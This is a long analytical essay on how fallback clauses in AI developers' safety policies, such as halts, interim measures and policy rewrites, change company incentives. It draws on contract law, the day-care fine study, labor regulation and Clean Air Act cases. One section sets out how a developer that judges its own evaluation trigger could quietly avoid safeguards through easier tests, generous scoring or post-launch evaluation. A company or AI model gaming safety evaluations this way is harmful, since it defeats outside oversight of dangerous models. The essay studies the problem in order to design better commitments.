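A company usually writes its own safety policy and can change it. Let A be the burden of changing it, which might include an argument with the board, bad press and a few resignations. A company facing a fallback will rewrite the policy if A is less than F, so the burden it faces is at most the smaller of F and A.

If A is 15, the company can avoid the halt at a cost of 15 instead of 100. Missing the safeguard then costs 0.8 × 15 + 10 = 22, so the company chooses to miss it. Missing it under the interim-measures clause also costs 22. The two clauses look very different but have the same effect on the company, and a harsher halt would change nothing.

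The company can do better still by deleting the safeguard duty before it falls due. It then pays 15 but avoids the reputational loss of 10, because it has not missed the duty. This company will install the safeguard only if A is more than 40, the cost of the safeguard.

A high A has a drawback, because it also discourages honest corrections. Some thresholds are badly chosen, and a company should be able to fix them. The value of A also varies with timing, since a rewrite just before a deadline probably attracts more suspicion than the same rewrite in a routine annual review. This is one reason the timing of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite matters.

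### If the company judges the trigger

So far the company has had no say in whether the safeguard is due. Now suppose an evaluation gives a worrying result and the company decides whether it counts as the trigger. If the company stays silent, there is a one-in-five chance that someone exposes the decision and the company loses 150, so its expected loss from silence is 30.

| Fallback | Declare and install | Declare and miss | Stay silent | Cheapest choice |
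|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish an explanation | 40 | 10.8 | 30 | Declare, then explain |
| Use interim measures | 40 | 26 | 30 | Declare, then use interim measures |
| Halt until ready | 40 | 90 | 30 | Stay silent |

When the company did not control the trigger, an obligation to halt was the only fallback that led it to build the safeguard. Now that the company controls the trigger, the same obligation leads to no safeguard, no halt and no warning to anyone outside. An obligation to take interim measures at least leads to an honest declaration and some protection.

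The problem is worse if the safeguard takes a year to build. The company then cannot choose to declare and install, so under the halt declaring costs 90 and silence costs 30. Silence saves it 60 instead of 10, and would save 140 if the halt cost 200 instead of 100. Under the original halt, declaring would be cheaper only if the chance of exposure were above 27 percent if the safeguard could be installed at once, and above 60 percent if it could not. A company that already had the safeguard in place would lose nothing by declaring.

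A company can stay silent without lying. It can choose an easier test, put less effort into finding out what the model can do, read a borderline score generously, or schedule the evaluation for after the launch. Some of the people doing this may sincerely believe they are being reasonable.

One remedy is to penalize silence. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner proposed a version of this for contract law in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). Courts need default rules for matters that a contract does not mention. Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a default that one party would dislike, so that this party has a reason to speak up. They called this a penalty default. A common view had been that courts should choose whatever most parties would have wanted.

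Their best-known example comes from *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A carrier delivered a broken mill shaft late, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier could not reasonably have foreseen them. Under this rule, a customer with an unusual amount at stake has to say so in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

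Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar rule, which required Anthropic to treat a model as above a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. Under such a rule, a company in the example that said nothing would face the halt, so silence would cost it 90 instead of 30. A company with a harmless model would pay for a thorough test costing, say, 5, and a company with a dangerous model would install the safeguard. But this works only if someone else judges the evidence, because a company that judges its own evidence could avoid the halt by judging it generously.

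Legal scholars still dispute how useful penalty defaults are. In a 2006 exchange, Eric Posner claimed that contract law contains none, and Maskin, in *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules*, asked whether they have any theoretical rationale. Ayres replied that contract law does contain them and should. Safety policies avoid part of this dispute because their drafters can write the presumption in.

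### Prices and sanctions

In the model, every fallback is a cost, which leaves out whether the company was allowed to miss the safeguard. Cooter (1984) built a theory on this distinction in *Prices and Sanctions*. A price is money paid for doing something permitted, and a sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden. Cooter thought lawyers tended to overlook prices and economists to overlook sanctions.

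Prices and sanctions affect behaviour differently. Someone who wants slightly more of a priced good pays slightly more, so many people are close to the point where a small price change would change their minds. A sanction imposes a penalty as soon as someone crosses a line. The penalty is usually more than enough to deter most people, so making it somewhat larger or smaller has little effect. People respond much more to a change in where the line is.

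The halt in the example works like a sanction in this respect. If its cost fell from 100 to 80, missing the safeguard would still cost 74, and the company would still install it. But if the policy accepted a looser security standard that cost 25 to meet, the company would save 15 even if the halt stayed the same. So the definition of the safeguard deserves at least as much scrutiny as the severity of the fallback. Whatever its merits, Anthropic's 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders from its security standard loosened the definition in this way.

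Cooter also proposed a rule for choosing between sanctions and prices. According to a review of the article, published in the journal *Regulation* in 1985, officials should use sanctions when they know how people should behave but cannot measure the harm in each case, and prices when they can measure the harm but do not know how much of the activity is best. For doubtful cases, the review suggests checking how the amount is set. A price usually varies with the harm and does not depend on the person's state of mind, while a sanction is usually heavier for deliberate wrongdoing. On this test, a pause that lasts just as long for a reckless company as for an unlucky one looks more like a price, even if the miss is labeled a violation in the policy.

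### The day-care experiment

People do not always treat a penalty as the person who set it intended. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) demonstrated this in a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when parents were late. The contract did not mention any consequence for lateness.

For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came ten or more minutes late, while the other four centres served as a control group. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

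The six centres averaged 8 late arrivals each per week before the fine, about 16 during it, and almost 19 in the four weeks after it ended. The control centres started at 10 and gradually fell to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that they cannot tell from their data which is right. In the first, parents are selfish but do not know whether the owner would expel a child if they abused her patience, so they hold back. When she introduces a small fine, they infer that she is mild and that nothing worse will follow. Dropping the fine does not make her seem any stricter, so they go on being late. In the second explanation, parents had felt that they should not exploit a teacher's generosity. Once there was a fine, they saw her extra time as a service they could buy, and they bought as much as they liked.

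The first explanation applies fairly well to safety policies. Suppose a policy requires a safeguard but names no fallback. The company fears how customers, staff or the government might react if it misses the requirement, and estimates the total cost of a miss at 45. Installing the safeguard costs 40, so the company installs it. The company then adds a clause allowing interim measures. Everyone now knows what will happen after a miss, and the expected cost of one falls to 26. That is less than the cost of the safeguard, so the company no longer installs it.

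The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein looked into how the researchers had collected the experiment's data and questioned its reliability. In complaints that Econlib quoted in 2005, he said that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. He blamed the researchers, the journal's review process and the economists who had publicised the result uncritically.

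*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reports a follow-up with some changes that Rubinstein had suggested, including that the managers agree to let him call them. The study again used ten centres, four of them as controls, and a 10-shekel fine, but it ran for 18 weeks and kept records for each family. Lateness rose under the fine and rose further after it ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. This answers some of the criticism, though the same two researchers ran both studies.

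Other researchers have had mixed results. In an online survey that presented the day-care story as a written scenario, respondents said that a fine would make them late less often, and they returned to their earlier answers once it was removed. Their answers may not match what they would actually do. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019), people accepted payment for a task and could then break the contract, which left a partner with extra work. Average performance was the same with no fine, a small fine, and a fine in proportion to the extra work, but people who cared about others performed less well when there was a fine, and selfish people performed better. When the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, so that it no longer looked like compensation, the people who cared about others complied more.

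The form of the payment can matter too. In *Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024), participants in an online game could take money from someone else. A fee they had to pay before taking anything reduced the total taken, while a fine of the same size afterwards had no significant overall effect. Under both, people took money less often, but took more when they did. They seem to have wanted to get their money's worth once they had paid.

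Larger penalties can deter. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection in a Series of Experiments* uses traffic data from the United States and Israel and finds that drivers run far fewer red lights when the fine or the chance of being caught goes up. Gneezy and Rustichini put the Israeli fine for running a red light at 1,000 shekels, a hundred times the day-care fine, and accept that a large enough fine would have made parents arrive on time.

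The day-care result is most relevant to small, explicit fallbacks added where uncertainty or conscience had been restraining people. In an AI company, staff might object on grounds of conscience to a launch without safeguards, but they may find it harder to explain what is wrong if the policy lists an approved alternative. The result does not hold for all fines, however, and a company with a finance department is in a very different position from a parent delayed at work.

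### When a cheap fallback is good policy

A harsh fallback isn't always best, because sometimes the company ought to miss the safeguard. Suppose the safeguard would prevent harm worth 60, and nobody knows in advance whether it will cost 40 or 400. A strict duty would make the company install it even if it cost 400. A fallback payment of 62.5 would instead make the average cost of missing the safeguard 0.8 × 62.5 + 10 = 60, which equals the harm. The company would then install the safeguard if it cost 40 and pay if it cost 400, which is the right choice in both cases.

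Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, worked out a scheme like this for pollution. Firms hold tradable licences to pollute. A firm that pollutes beyond its licences pays a fixed charge for each extra unit, and a firm with unused licences receives a subsidy. No firm will spend more on cleaning up a unit than the charge for polluting, so the charge caps the cost of compliance if cleanup is harder than the regulator expected. The subsidy gives firms a reason to clean up further if cleanup is easy.

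The cap makes sense if the regulator can estimate the harm and someone can repair it. Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, explains that if compensation leaves victims exactly as well off as before, they have no reason to mind what the injurer does, so the law can leave the injurer free to choose. A court can set the sum for a wrecked car because the car has a market price, but a parent may feel that no amount of money could make up for the death of a child. For harms like that, Cooter thinks the law should aim to deter by taking away more than the wrongdoer gained, whatever the victim's loss. In the example, the company gains 40 by skipping the safeguard, so the expected penalty has to exceed 40, which is the same condition as in the model.

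Cooter also gives a way to set damages for harms that money cannot compensate. If the community expects people to spend B on a precaution that lowers the probability of an accident by p, liability should be B/p. For example, if the expected precaution costs $100 and lowers the risk of a child's death by 1 in 10,000, liability should be $1 million. A company that expects to pay $1 million if the child dies would break even by buying the precaution.

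By Cooter's calculation, the liability would have to be $400 billion to give a company enough reason to buy a $40 million safeguard that lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. The calculation assumes that wrongdoers are rational, well informed and solvent, but very few companies could pay that much. A company that would go bankrupt long before paying it has too little reason to buy the safeguard. After a sufficiently bad catastrophe, there might be no court to collect the money, and few of the victims would be alive to receive it.

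Research on pollution gives another reason for caution. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when control costs are uncertain, the choice between a charge and a fixed limit depends on how steeply harm rises compared with cost. If a little more pollution does vastly more harm, a limit is safer, because under a charge a mistake about costs lets the extra pollution through. In *Losses from effluent taxes and quotas under uncertainty*, Watson and Ridker (1984) replaced the straight-line relationships used in early analyses with curves estimated from data. Nobody has comparable data for engineered pandemics or stolen model weights, but the harm probably rises very steeply once a model can give a novice the missing steps.

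For catastrophic risks, a fallback has to reduce the danger directly, before anyone is hurt, and its cost to the company matters less. A halt can do this if the company also keeps the existing weights safe. Interim measures can do it too. If they cost 20 and protect people as well as the safeguard that costs 40, the company should use them, and the policy was wrong to require the more expensive option. But if they leave half the risk in place, charging the company another 20 doesn't protect people from the remaining risk unless it persuades the company to build the safeguard.

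## What have fallback duties done in labor regulation?

Labor law has used fallback duties for decades, and economists and government auditors have collected data on what employers did. These data provide some evidence on whether a fallback leads people to perform the primary obligation. The best data cover layoff notice in the United States and disability quotas in Austria. There are fewer data on American noise rules and a factory safety agreement in Bangladesh, but both are more similar to an AI developer's promise.

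### Layoff notice in the United States

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act took effect in 1989 and applies to employers with 100 or more workers, not counting most part-timers. Under the Act, an employer "shall not order" a plant closing or mass layoff until 60 days after it gives written notice to the workers or their union, the state and the local government. The Act covers closings in which at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs, and layoffs of at least 500 people, or of at least 50 who make up about a third or more of the site's workforce.

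An employer that gives too little notice owes each worker back pay and benefits for each day of missing notice, up to 60 days. It can also owe the local government up to $500 a day, unless it pays the workers within three weeks. A judge may reduce these sums if the employer had reasonable grounds for thinking it was obeying the law. Federal courts may not use the Act to stop the layoff.

The wording makes back pay a contrary-to-duty obligation, since an employer that pays it has still violated the Act. Holmes's bad man would see a choice between giving notice and paying a limited sum. According to GAO's *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003), a report by Congress's audit office, all but one of the federal appeals courts that had ruled on how to calculate back pay counted only working days, about 42 in a 60-day period. An employer with 100 workers who each earn $200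 a day would owe at most $840,000 in back pay in those courts, and $1.2 million in the one that counted calendar days. An employer that gives proper notice pays similar wages and gets two months' work for them, so it would gain little by withholding notice if the workers were certain to sue. But no agency enforces the Act, and an employer whose workers never go to court may pay nothing.

The Act has three release clauses. A company about to close a site may give shorter notice if it was seeking capital or business that could have kept the site open, and reasonably believed that an announcement would stop it from getting them. An employer may also give shorter notice if it could not reasonably have foreseen what caused the layoff. The third clause covers natural disasters. An employer that relies on any of them must still give as much notice as is practicable and briefly explain why the notice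 is short. In *Watts v. Marco Holdings*, a 1998 case in Mississippi, the employer might have qualified for a shorter period, but it lost because it had given no notice or explanation. The judge halved what the employer owed because it had acted in good faith.

A clause about unforeseeable events can release many employers at once. *Warning Layoffs Ahead*, by the data company Revelio Labs, reports that only 13 percent of the layoff notices employers filed in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, came at least 60 days ahead. By 2024 the share was over 60 percent.

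GAO's auditors estimated that the Act applied to 1,974 of the 8,350 large layoffs and plant closures in 2001. Employers had sent the state a notice for 717 of those, or 36 percent. Compliance was better for closures (46 percent) than for layoffs (26 percent), perhaps because the one-third rule makes layoffs harder to classify. These figures are estimates because the auditors matched unemployment-claims data with notices by employer name and state, and could not contact the employers to learn whether an exemption applied.

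Employers also sent 5,349 notices that year, far more than the Act seemed to require, yet most employers that probably had to give notice did not. Confusion about the thresholds explains some of this mismatch. Lawyers also told the auditors that some employers manipulated the numbers, or spread layoffs out so that no 90-day period contained enough of them to require notice.

Other employers may have used payments to avoid giving notice. Some offered money in place of notice, and some asked workers to sign away their rights under the Act, at times in exchange for severance pay. The Act makes the first option easier by subtracting wages and voluntary payments from what the employer owes, and courts have upheld waivers. Notice was also supposed to give state officials time to visit the site and offer retraining and job-search help before the workers scattered. Two months' pay doesn't provide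 that time, though it may satisfy the worker who receives it. The Labor Department held that failing to give notice does workers a significant disservice.

Giving notice does not seem to have burdened employers much. Of the 23 employers auditors spoke to that had given notice, 17 had seen some workers resign early, but only two called this a hardship, and two had experienced sabotage. The sample is small and includes only employers that chose to comply, and those that gave no notice may have had more to lose. Still, it suggests that the low compliance had more to do with weak enforcement than with the burden of the duty. GAO's *Dislocated Workers* (1993) had already suggested that Congress consider making the Labor Department responsible for enforcement, but Congress has not acted on the suggestion.

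Even so, the Act changed what employers did. Early researchers, whose data ended in 1991, found little effect. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act* (2024) extends the same survey of people who had lost jobs. The share who reported at least 30 days' written notice rose from about 9 percent in 1990–1991 to about 20 percent in 1992–1993, in every region of the country, and stayed near that level through 2022. (This is a share of all displaced workers, including many whom the Act does not protect, so it isn't comparable with GAO's 36 percent.)

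The delay occurred even though the penalty was the same in 1989 as in 1993. Workers filed few lawsuits in the first two years, and the number began to rise in 1991. The bank's economists suspect that employers at first did not know about the Act or doubted that anyone would enforce it. In the cost model, F stayed the same and q rose, although the timing alone cannot prove that lawsuits made the difference.

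In 2009 New York raised the required notice from 60 days to 90, and the median notice there rose from close to 60 days to close to 90. There was no such rise in Illinois, which kept the 60-day requirement. New York's longer requirement did not come with a harsher penalty. The law, as the New York State Senate publishes it, caps liability at 60 days' pay, so an employer that gives no notice owes no more than one that gives 30 days. This fits Cooter's claim that people react strongly to where a line is. But the median covers only employers that filed a notice, which were presumably the most inclined to comply.

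It is less clear whether extending the duty to more employers helps. The Cleveland economists found no convincing effect in three large states, though their samples for single states were small. Malik and Rabier (2025), in *A Word of WARN-ing*, pooled seven states and found that the new laws made 30 days' notice about 4 percentage points more likely. They also estimate that such notice reduces joblessness right after a layoff by 4 to 7 points, with the largest benefit for low-skill workers. Their evidence of any lasting benefit is weaker, and they describe their statistical method as having only modest power.

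New Jersey used to require severance pay only as a fallback, when an employer failed to give notice of layoffs. The employer then owed each worker a week's pay per year of service. According to JD Supra's *Amendments to NJ WARN Act Bring Stricter Requirements*, employers now owe that amount even if they give notice on time, and four more weeks' pay if the notice is late. An employer laying off someone with ten years' service used to save ten weeks' pay by giving notice on time, and now saves four. The amendment is better for that worker, who gets the ten weeks' pay in any case, but it gives the employer less reason to send the notice.

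### A levy for unfilled places

Austria requires firms to employ one registered disabled worker for every 25 non-disabled workers. The fallback is a tax on each place a firm leaves unfilled, which in 2006 was €206 a month, about 6.3 percent of an average wage. A federal office checks every firm's payroll on the first day of each month and collects the tax, so a firm has almost no chance of avoiding it. The revenue mostly subsidises firms that do employ disabled people.

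Lalive, Wuellrich and Zweimüller (2013), in *Do Financial Incentives Affect Firms' Demand For Disabled Workers?*, measured the tax's effect with a regression-discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. A firm that employs no disabled person owes the tax if it has 25 non-disabled workers, but not if it has 24. Firms of these two sizes should otherwise be very similar, so if those with 25 employ more disabled people, the tax is the likely reason.

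The comparison fails if firms choose their side of the cutoff. Suppose a firm that is determined not to hire disabled workers stops growing at 24 workers. It lowers the average number of disabled workers in firms just below the cutoff, and the average just above is higher than it would be if the firm had kept growing. The tax then looks more effective than it is. Lalive and colleagues found that firms do manipulate their size this way, so they calculated a lower and an upper bound for the effect. Even the lower bound was positive.

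Firms at the cutoff each employed about 0.04 more disabled workers than they would have without the tax, or one more for every 25 firms, an increase of 12 percent. Larger firms hired about 0.08 more disabled workers for each additional place they had to fill. The effect was stronger in low-wage firms, where a flat tax is larger relative to wages. Raising the tax strengthened the effect, while paying a bonus to firms that exceeded their quota slightly weakened it.

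The effect is real but small, and some of the shortfall was unavoidable. *Do Financial Incentives for Firms Promote Employment of Disabled Workers?* (2009), an earlier draft by the same economists, notes that registered disabled people made up about 2 percent of the workforce in 1999, when the quota required 4 percent. Many firms were therefore going to pay whatever they did. The draft also reports that about half of the extra workers already worked for the firm when they registered as disabled, 42 percent worked for another firm, and only 8 percent had no job. These shares are rough, because the published article lowered the draft's main estimate, but they suggest that a firm can often meet a quota without giving work to anyone who lacked it.

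A heavier levy seems to have a larger effect. Hungary raised its tax from a very low level to 170 percent of the lowest wage cost of meeting the quota. *The Effects of a Disability Employment Quota* (2022) estimates that this added 0.24 to 0.29 disabled workers per firm, after allowing for firms that stayed below the size threshold. The two countries' rules differ, so the sixfold gap with Austria is not all due to the size of the tax. Still, Hungarian firms apparently responded strongly when complying became cheaper than paying the tax, as firms that compare the two costs should.

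Germany requires larger employers to fill 5 percent of their jobs with disabled workers. It charges employers that fall short, and those that employ no disabled workers pay the highest rate. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit (2026), the federal employment agency, lists rates of €155 to €815 a month per unfilled place for firms with at least 60 workers. For a firm with 100 workers, which must fill five places, the charges are as follows.

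| Disabled workers employed | Monthly rate per unfilled place | Monthly levy | Saved by the latest hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €815 | €4,075 | – |
| 1 | €405 | €1,620 | €2,455 |
| 2 | €275 | €825 | €795 |
| 3 | €155 | €310 | €515 |
| 4 | €155 | €155 | €155 |
| 5 | none due | €0 | €155 |

The first disabled person an employer hires reduces its levy by far more than all the later hires together. The scale therefore puts the most pressure on employers that have been paying the levy and ignoring the quota, and very little on those that have nearly met it. Germany also makes clear that the levy does not replace the quota. A notice on the FIM-Portal, a government site that describes public services, states that paying the levy does not cancel an employer's duty to employ disabled people. AI developers tend to leave open whether meeting a fallback obligation cancels the original commitment.

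### Noise controls and earplugs

Safety regulators generally prefer removing a hazard to giving workers equipment that protects them from it. Under the American rule on workplace noise, which dates from 1971, an employer must first use "feasible administrative or engineering controls" if noise exceeds the limit. Engineering controls include quieter machines and soundproof enclosures, and administrative controls include rotating staff so that nobody spends long in the noisy area. If these controls fail to bring the noise within the limit, the employer must provide protective equipment such as earplugs.

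So earplugs are the fallback tier, and whether an employer can rely on them instead of engineering controls depends on what "feasible" means. If it means "possible", few employers can skip the controls, but most can if it means "worth the money". The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA 2010) describes how it and an independent review commission, which hears employers' appeals, moved from one meaning to the other and back.

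In its early years OSHA penalised employers that could afford engineering controls and did not use them. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission ruled in 1976 that costs and benefits both mattered. The following year it decided that a food company did not have to quiet its plants, because the hearing loss this would prevent was not life-threatening or, in most cases, seriously debilitating. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that "feasible", in the part of the safety law about toxic substances, means "capable of being done" and does not allow costs to be weighed against benefits. An appeals court decided that this ruling did not bind the commission in noise cases, but a month later, in December 1982, the commission adopted the Supreme Court's meaning. In 1984 it went back to weighing costs, with two commissioners voting for the change for different reasons.

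OSHA had by then changed its own practice. From December 1983 it let employers rely on hearing protectors, along with hearing tests and training, whenever this cost less than engineering controls, unless the noise was so loud that protectors could not reliably bring it down to the limit. Suppose a quieter machine costs $50,000 and a hearing programme $10,000. The rule as written required an employer that could afford the machine to buy it, but the 1983 policy let the employer choose the hearing programme instead, even if it protected workers less well.

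A dissenting commissioner warned in 1984 that the cost test would virtually eliminate engineering controls, since earplugs are almost always cheaper. By 2010 OSHA agreed, and acknowledged that it rarely cited employers for not using engineering controls. It also observed that the test compared only the costs of the two methods and did not really weigh their benefits. The 1971 wording was still in force, but in practice the fallback had become the normal way to comply.

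In October 2010 OSHA proposed to treat a control as affordable unless its cost threatened the employer's ability to stay in business. An employer could not use that excuse if it was in trouble because it had lagged behind its industry on safety. Without this exception, a firm could neglect safety for years and then argue that catching up would ruin it.

The US Department of Labor announced the withdrawal of the proposal on 19 January 2011, two months before the end of a public comment period it had recently extended. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA withdraws proposed noise interpretation*, OSHA's head, David Michaels, cited concerns about resources, public outreach and costs. OSHA kept its existing policy, which it had described as contrary to the plain meaning of the rule.

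The evidence here is weaker than for the quotas. OSHA was arguing for a change when it wrote that engineering controls generally work better, and it did not estimate how much hearing loss the 1983 policy had caused. But it was in a good position to know how rarely it issued citations.

### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, then negotiated the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with clothing brands. Signing was voluntary. The Independent's *Trade unions reach $2.3m settlement on Bangladeshi textile factory safety* reports about 200 signatories, including H&M, Adidas and Primark. The Accord covered 2.5 million workers, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*.

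Factories had to accept inspections and repair any defects the inspectors found. A dangerous building might have to close during repairs, and a factory that refused to cooperate would lose its customers. The brands had to make their suppliers meet these duties and ensure that the suppliers could afford to. If a brand did not, the unions could take it to binding arbitration.

The unions brought two arbitration cases under the Bangladesh Accord, alleging that two brands had not made factories fix hazards in time and had not ensured that there was money for the repairs. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered the cases. In September 2017 the three arbitrators issued the court's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), which dealt with an objection to the claims' admissibility and with how much of the proceedings to make public. One brand settled that December and the other in January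 2018. The court's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that the arbitrators closed both cases on 17 July.

The second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for the unions' work, IndustriALL reported. The repair money comes to at most about $13,000 per factory. The unions said the two settlements together would ensure repairs at over 200 factories, according to the law firm LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018). The brands had met all the terms by July 2018, according to IndustriALL (2018).

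The money went to the overdue repairs, so the fallback served the same purpose as the primary obligation. Back pay under the WARN Act does this only in part. The settlements were less useful as a guide for other brands, because the two companies' names are secret and the arbitrators never ruled on how quickly a brand had to act or how much it had to contribute. The two cases were the first arbitrations under the Accord, more than three years after it began, perhaps because most brands were complying or because the unions could afford to pursue only the worst cases. IndustriALL credits the settlements to lawyers who worked for free.

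### How far these cases resemble an AI developer's promise

In each case an outsider could enforce the fallback, and much depended on whether it did. Austria's Federal Welfare Office checks every firm each month and levies the tax, and even a modest tax has a measurable effect. American workers have to sue to enforce the WARN Act, and employers took little notice of it until some did. In the noise case, the outsider itself relaxed the rule. AI developers' safety frameworks usually leave enforcement to the developer's own officers and board.

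| Case | Closest part of an AI policy | Where the likeness ends |
|---|---|---|
| WARN Act | A duty to wait before acting, with release clauses | An employer can go ahead and pay afterwards |
| Disability quotas | A running cost for each missing safeguard | The cost is small, and the state collects it |
| Noise rule | Interim measures in place of a full safeguard | A regulator and a tribunal decide what is feasible |
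| Bangladesh Accord | A voluntary promise to stop until something is safe | Unions can take the signatory to arbitration |

Of the labor examples, disability employment quotas have the best evidence but are probably the least useful guide to AI commitments. An Austrian firm that leaves one quota place unfilled pays about €2,500 a year and can reconsider every month. The data cover almost 240,000 private firms, enough for economists to detect a change in behaviour at one firm in 25. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, and each may face a decision to pause only a few times, with hundreds of millions of dollars or more at stake. With so few decisions, nobody could tell from the record whether a fallback had made these companies 12 percent more likely to install a safeguard.

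Partial success is also more useful in employment than in AI security. Every job that the Austrian tax creates is worth having, even if most firms pay the tax instead. If a fallback persuades one AI developer in 25 to protect its model weights, thieves can still steal a dangerous model from the other 24.

OSHA's noise rule resembles AI developers' fallback commitments more closely than its subject suggests. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required stronger restrictions only if interim measures could not "adequately mitigate" the risk. A developer could gradually come to read "adequately" in a way that favors the cheaper option, as OSHA did with "feasible" even though it had no stake in any factory's profits. A developer interpreting its own policy does have a financial stake in the result. It is also likely to be under more time pressure than a factory owner choosing between a quieter machine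 and earplugs.

Of the four, the Accord is the closest to what developers have done, since companies wrote and signed it with no law requiring them to. The brands went further than the developers by making their promise to a specific party, the unions. When two brands fell short, the unions could bring a claim that the brands had agreed in advance to answer.

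## What have fallback duties done in environmental regulation?

Environmental regulators have used many kinds of fallback, including extra pollution controls held in reserve, payments in place of performance, fines for each substandard product, and new wetlands to replace drained ones. Bond investors have added another, a higher interest rate for companies that miss a climate target. In most of these cases the party bound by the duty did not write the fallback, but companies and governments still found ways to make it cheap.

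### Pollution controls held in reserve

Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on pollutants in outdoor air, and each state writes a plan for meeting them by a deadline. If an area exceeds a limit, its plan must cut emissions by a certain amount each year. The plan must also contain contingency measures, which are extra controls that must take effect "without further action by the State or the [EPA] Administrator" if the area falls behind or misses the deadline. The original controls stay in force, and the state still has to write a better plan.

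A state could meet this requirement at no extra cost by listing measures it had already taken. Arizona did this for the Phoenix area, which had missed its 1994 and 2001 deadlines for meeting the coarse dust limit, and then an extended deadline in 2006. Its 2012 plan listed five contingency measures, including paving dirt roads, lowering speed limits on them, and sweeping freeways. The state had already finished four of them and had bought the sweepers for the fifth. EPA approved the list because nothing in the Act stopped a state from acting early.

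The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that approval by two votes to one in *Bahr v. U.S. EPA* (2016). The Act requires measures "to be undertaken" if an area fails, and the majority held that this excludes roads already paved. The dissenting judge, Richard Clifton, replied that early paving removes dust sooner and still provides a margin if the rest of the plan falls short. He wrote that the majority's reading requires a state to leave useful measures undone until it fails. Another appeals court had accepted the same argument in 2004.

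Clifton's objection is serious, since people would rather breathe less dust now than later. But if the dust is still above the limit after the state has paved the roads, the same paving will not reduce it further. In *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2021), the D.C. Circuit agreed with the Bahr majority and described measures already in place as "simply measures that have failed". An AI developer could do what Arizona did by naming a misuse filter it already runs as its interim measure.

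California tried a different approach in the San Joaquin Valley, which has some of the worst air in the country. EPA had long recommended that contingency measures provide about one year's worth of progress, which for ozone in the Valley meant cutting emissions by 11.4 tons a day. California's only measure, ending an exemption for paint sold in small containers, would cut one ton a day. EPA accepted it by counting "surplus" reductions from programs already under way. In *Association of Irritated Residents v. U.S. EPA* (2021), the Ninth Circuit called this "a transparent effort to circumvent Bahr" and said EPA could not excuse a weak contingency measure by assuming it would not be needed.

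California's next plan, for fine particles, had three genuine contingency measures: tighter limits on wood burning, dust control on more open land, and smog checks for more cars. These would cut enough soot and dust but too little nitrogen oxide, a gas that forms particles in the air. EPA approved the plan anyway, because the state had explained why further measures were infeasible. The Ninth Circuit held in *Committee for a Better Arvin v. U.S. EPA* (August 2026) that the Act contains no exemption for infeasibility. Congress had mentioned feasibility in other parts of the Act but not in this one. The judges sent the rule back to EPA but kept the three measures in place in the meantime so that the Valley would not be left without any.

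Judge Daniel Bress, dissenting, thought the majority had misread what EPA and California meant by "feasible". On his account, the state had simply checked which measures could start in time. EPA expects a contingency measure to start within 60 days of its notice and to cut emissions within a year, or two at most. California had rejected electric water heaters and furnaces because manufacturers needed time to build them and officials would have to change building codes. It had also considered filters for restaurant charbroilers. San Francisco's and New York City's regulators already required them, but neither knew of any restaurant that had installed one.

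California exempts cars up to eight model years old from smog checks, and the smog-check measure lowers this limit to seven within 30 days of EPA's finding. The measure can start in time because the legislature had already given the state's air board the power to make the change, so no new law is needed after the failure.

Bress also raised a problem that the majority did not solve. California has adopted so many strict controls that it has few left to hold in reserve, so a state that has done a lot may find it harder to comply than one that has done little. The ruling also gives states some reason to save a good measure for later. But a feasibility exemption is risky too, as the history of the American noise rule shows. EPA's guidance had already said that with enough justification "a small amount of reductions may be reasonable". EPA relied on similar justifications when it approved a smaller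 backup for ozone in the Valley, in a rule that took effect in April 2026, and that approval now looks vulnerable too.

Even a measure that needs no further action takes effect only after someone announces the failure. The Valley's deadline for meeting the 1997 ozone standard was 15 June 2024. The EPA's *Finding of Failure To Attain the 1997 8-Hour Ozone Standards* (2025) was based on readings from 2021 to 2023, which the agency could have collected before the deadline passed. The EPA proposed the finding in July 2025, and it took effect on 27 October, more than 16 months after the deadline. California did not have to start the extra smog checks or charge fees to large polluters until then.

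Whether a fallback duty takes effect also depends on which readings count. EPA must ignore readings clearly caused by a natural event such as a dust storm or wildfire. In the 2016 Phoenix case, the Ninth Circuit let the agency exclude 135 readings above the dust limit. Later, Phoenix met the ozone standard only because EPA excluded six high readings. EPA then suspended the area's contingency requirement, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the agency's decisions in *Bahr v. Regan* (2021). The exclusions may well have been right, since states can't control wildfires, but they determined whether the area had failed to meet the standard.

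### Paying instead of buying renewable power

Twenty-seven US states and the District of Columbia require electricity suppliers to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. Suppliers prove compliance by submitting certificates, each representing one megawatt-hour of renewable power. In many states, a supplier without enough certificates can make an alternative compliance payment for each one it lacks.

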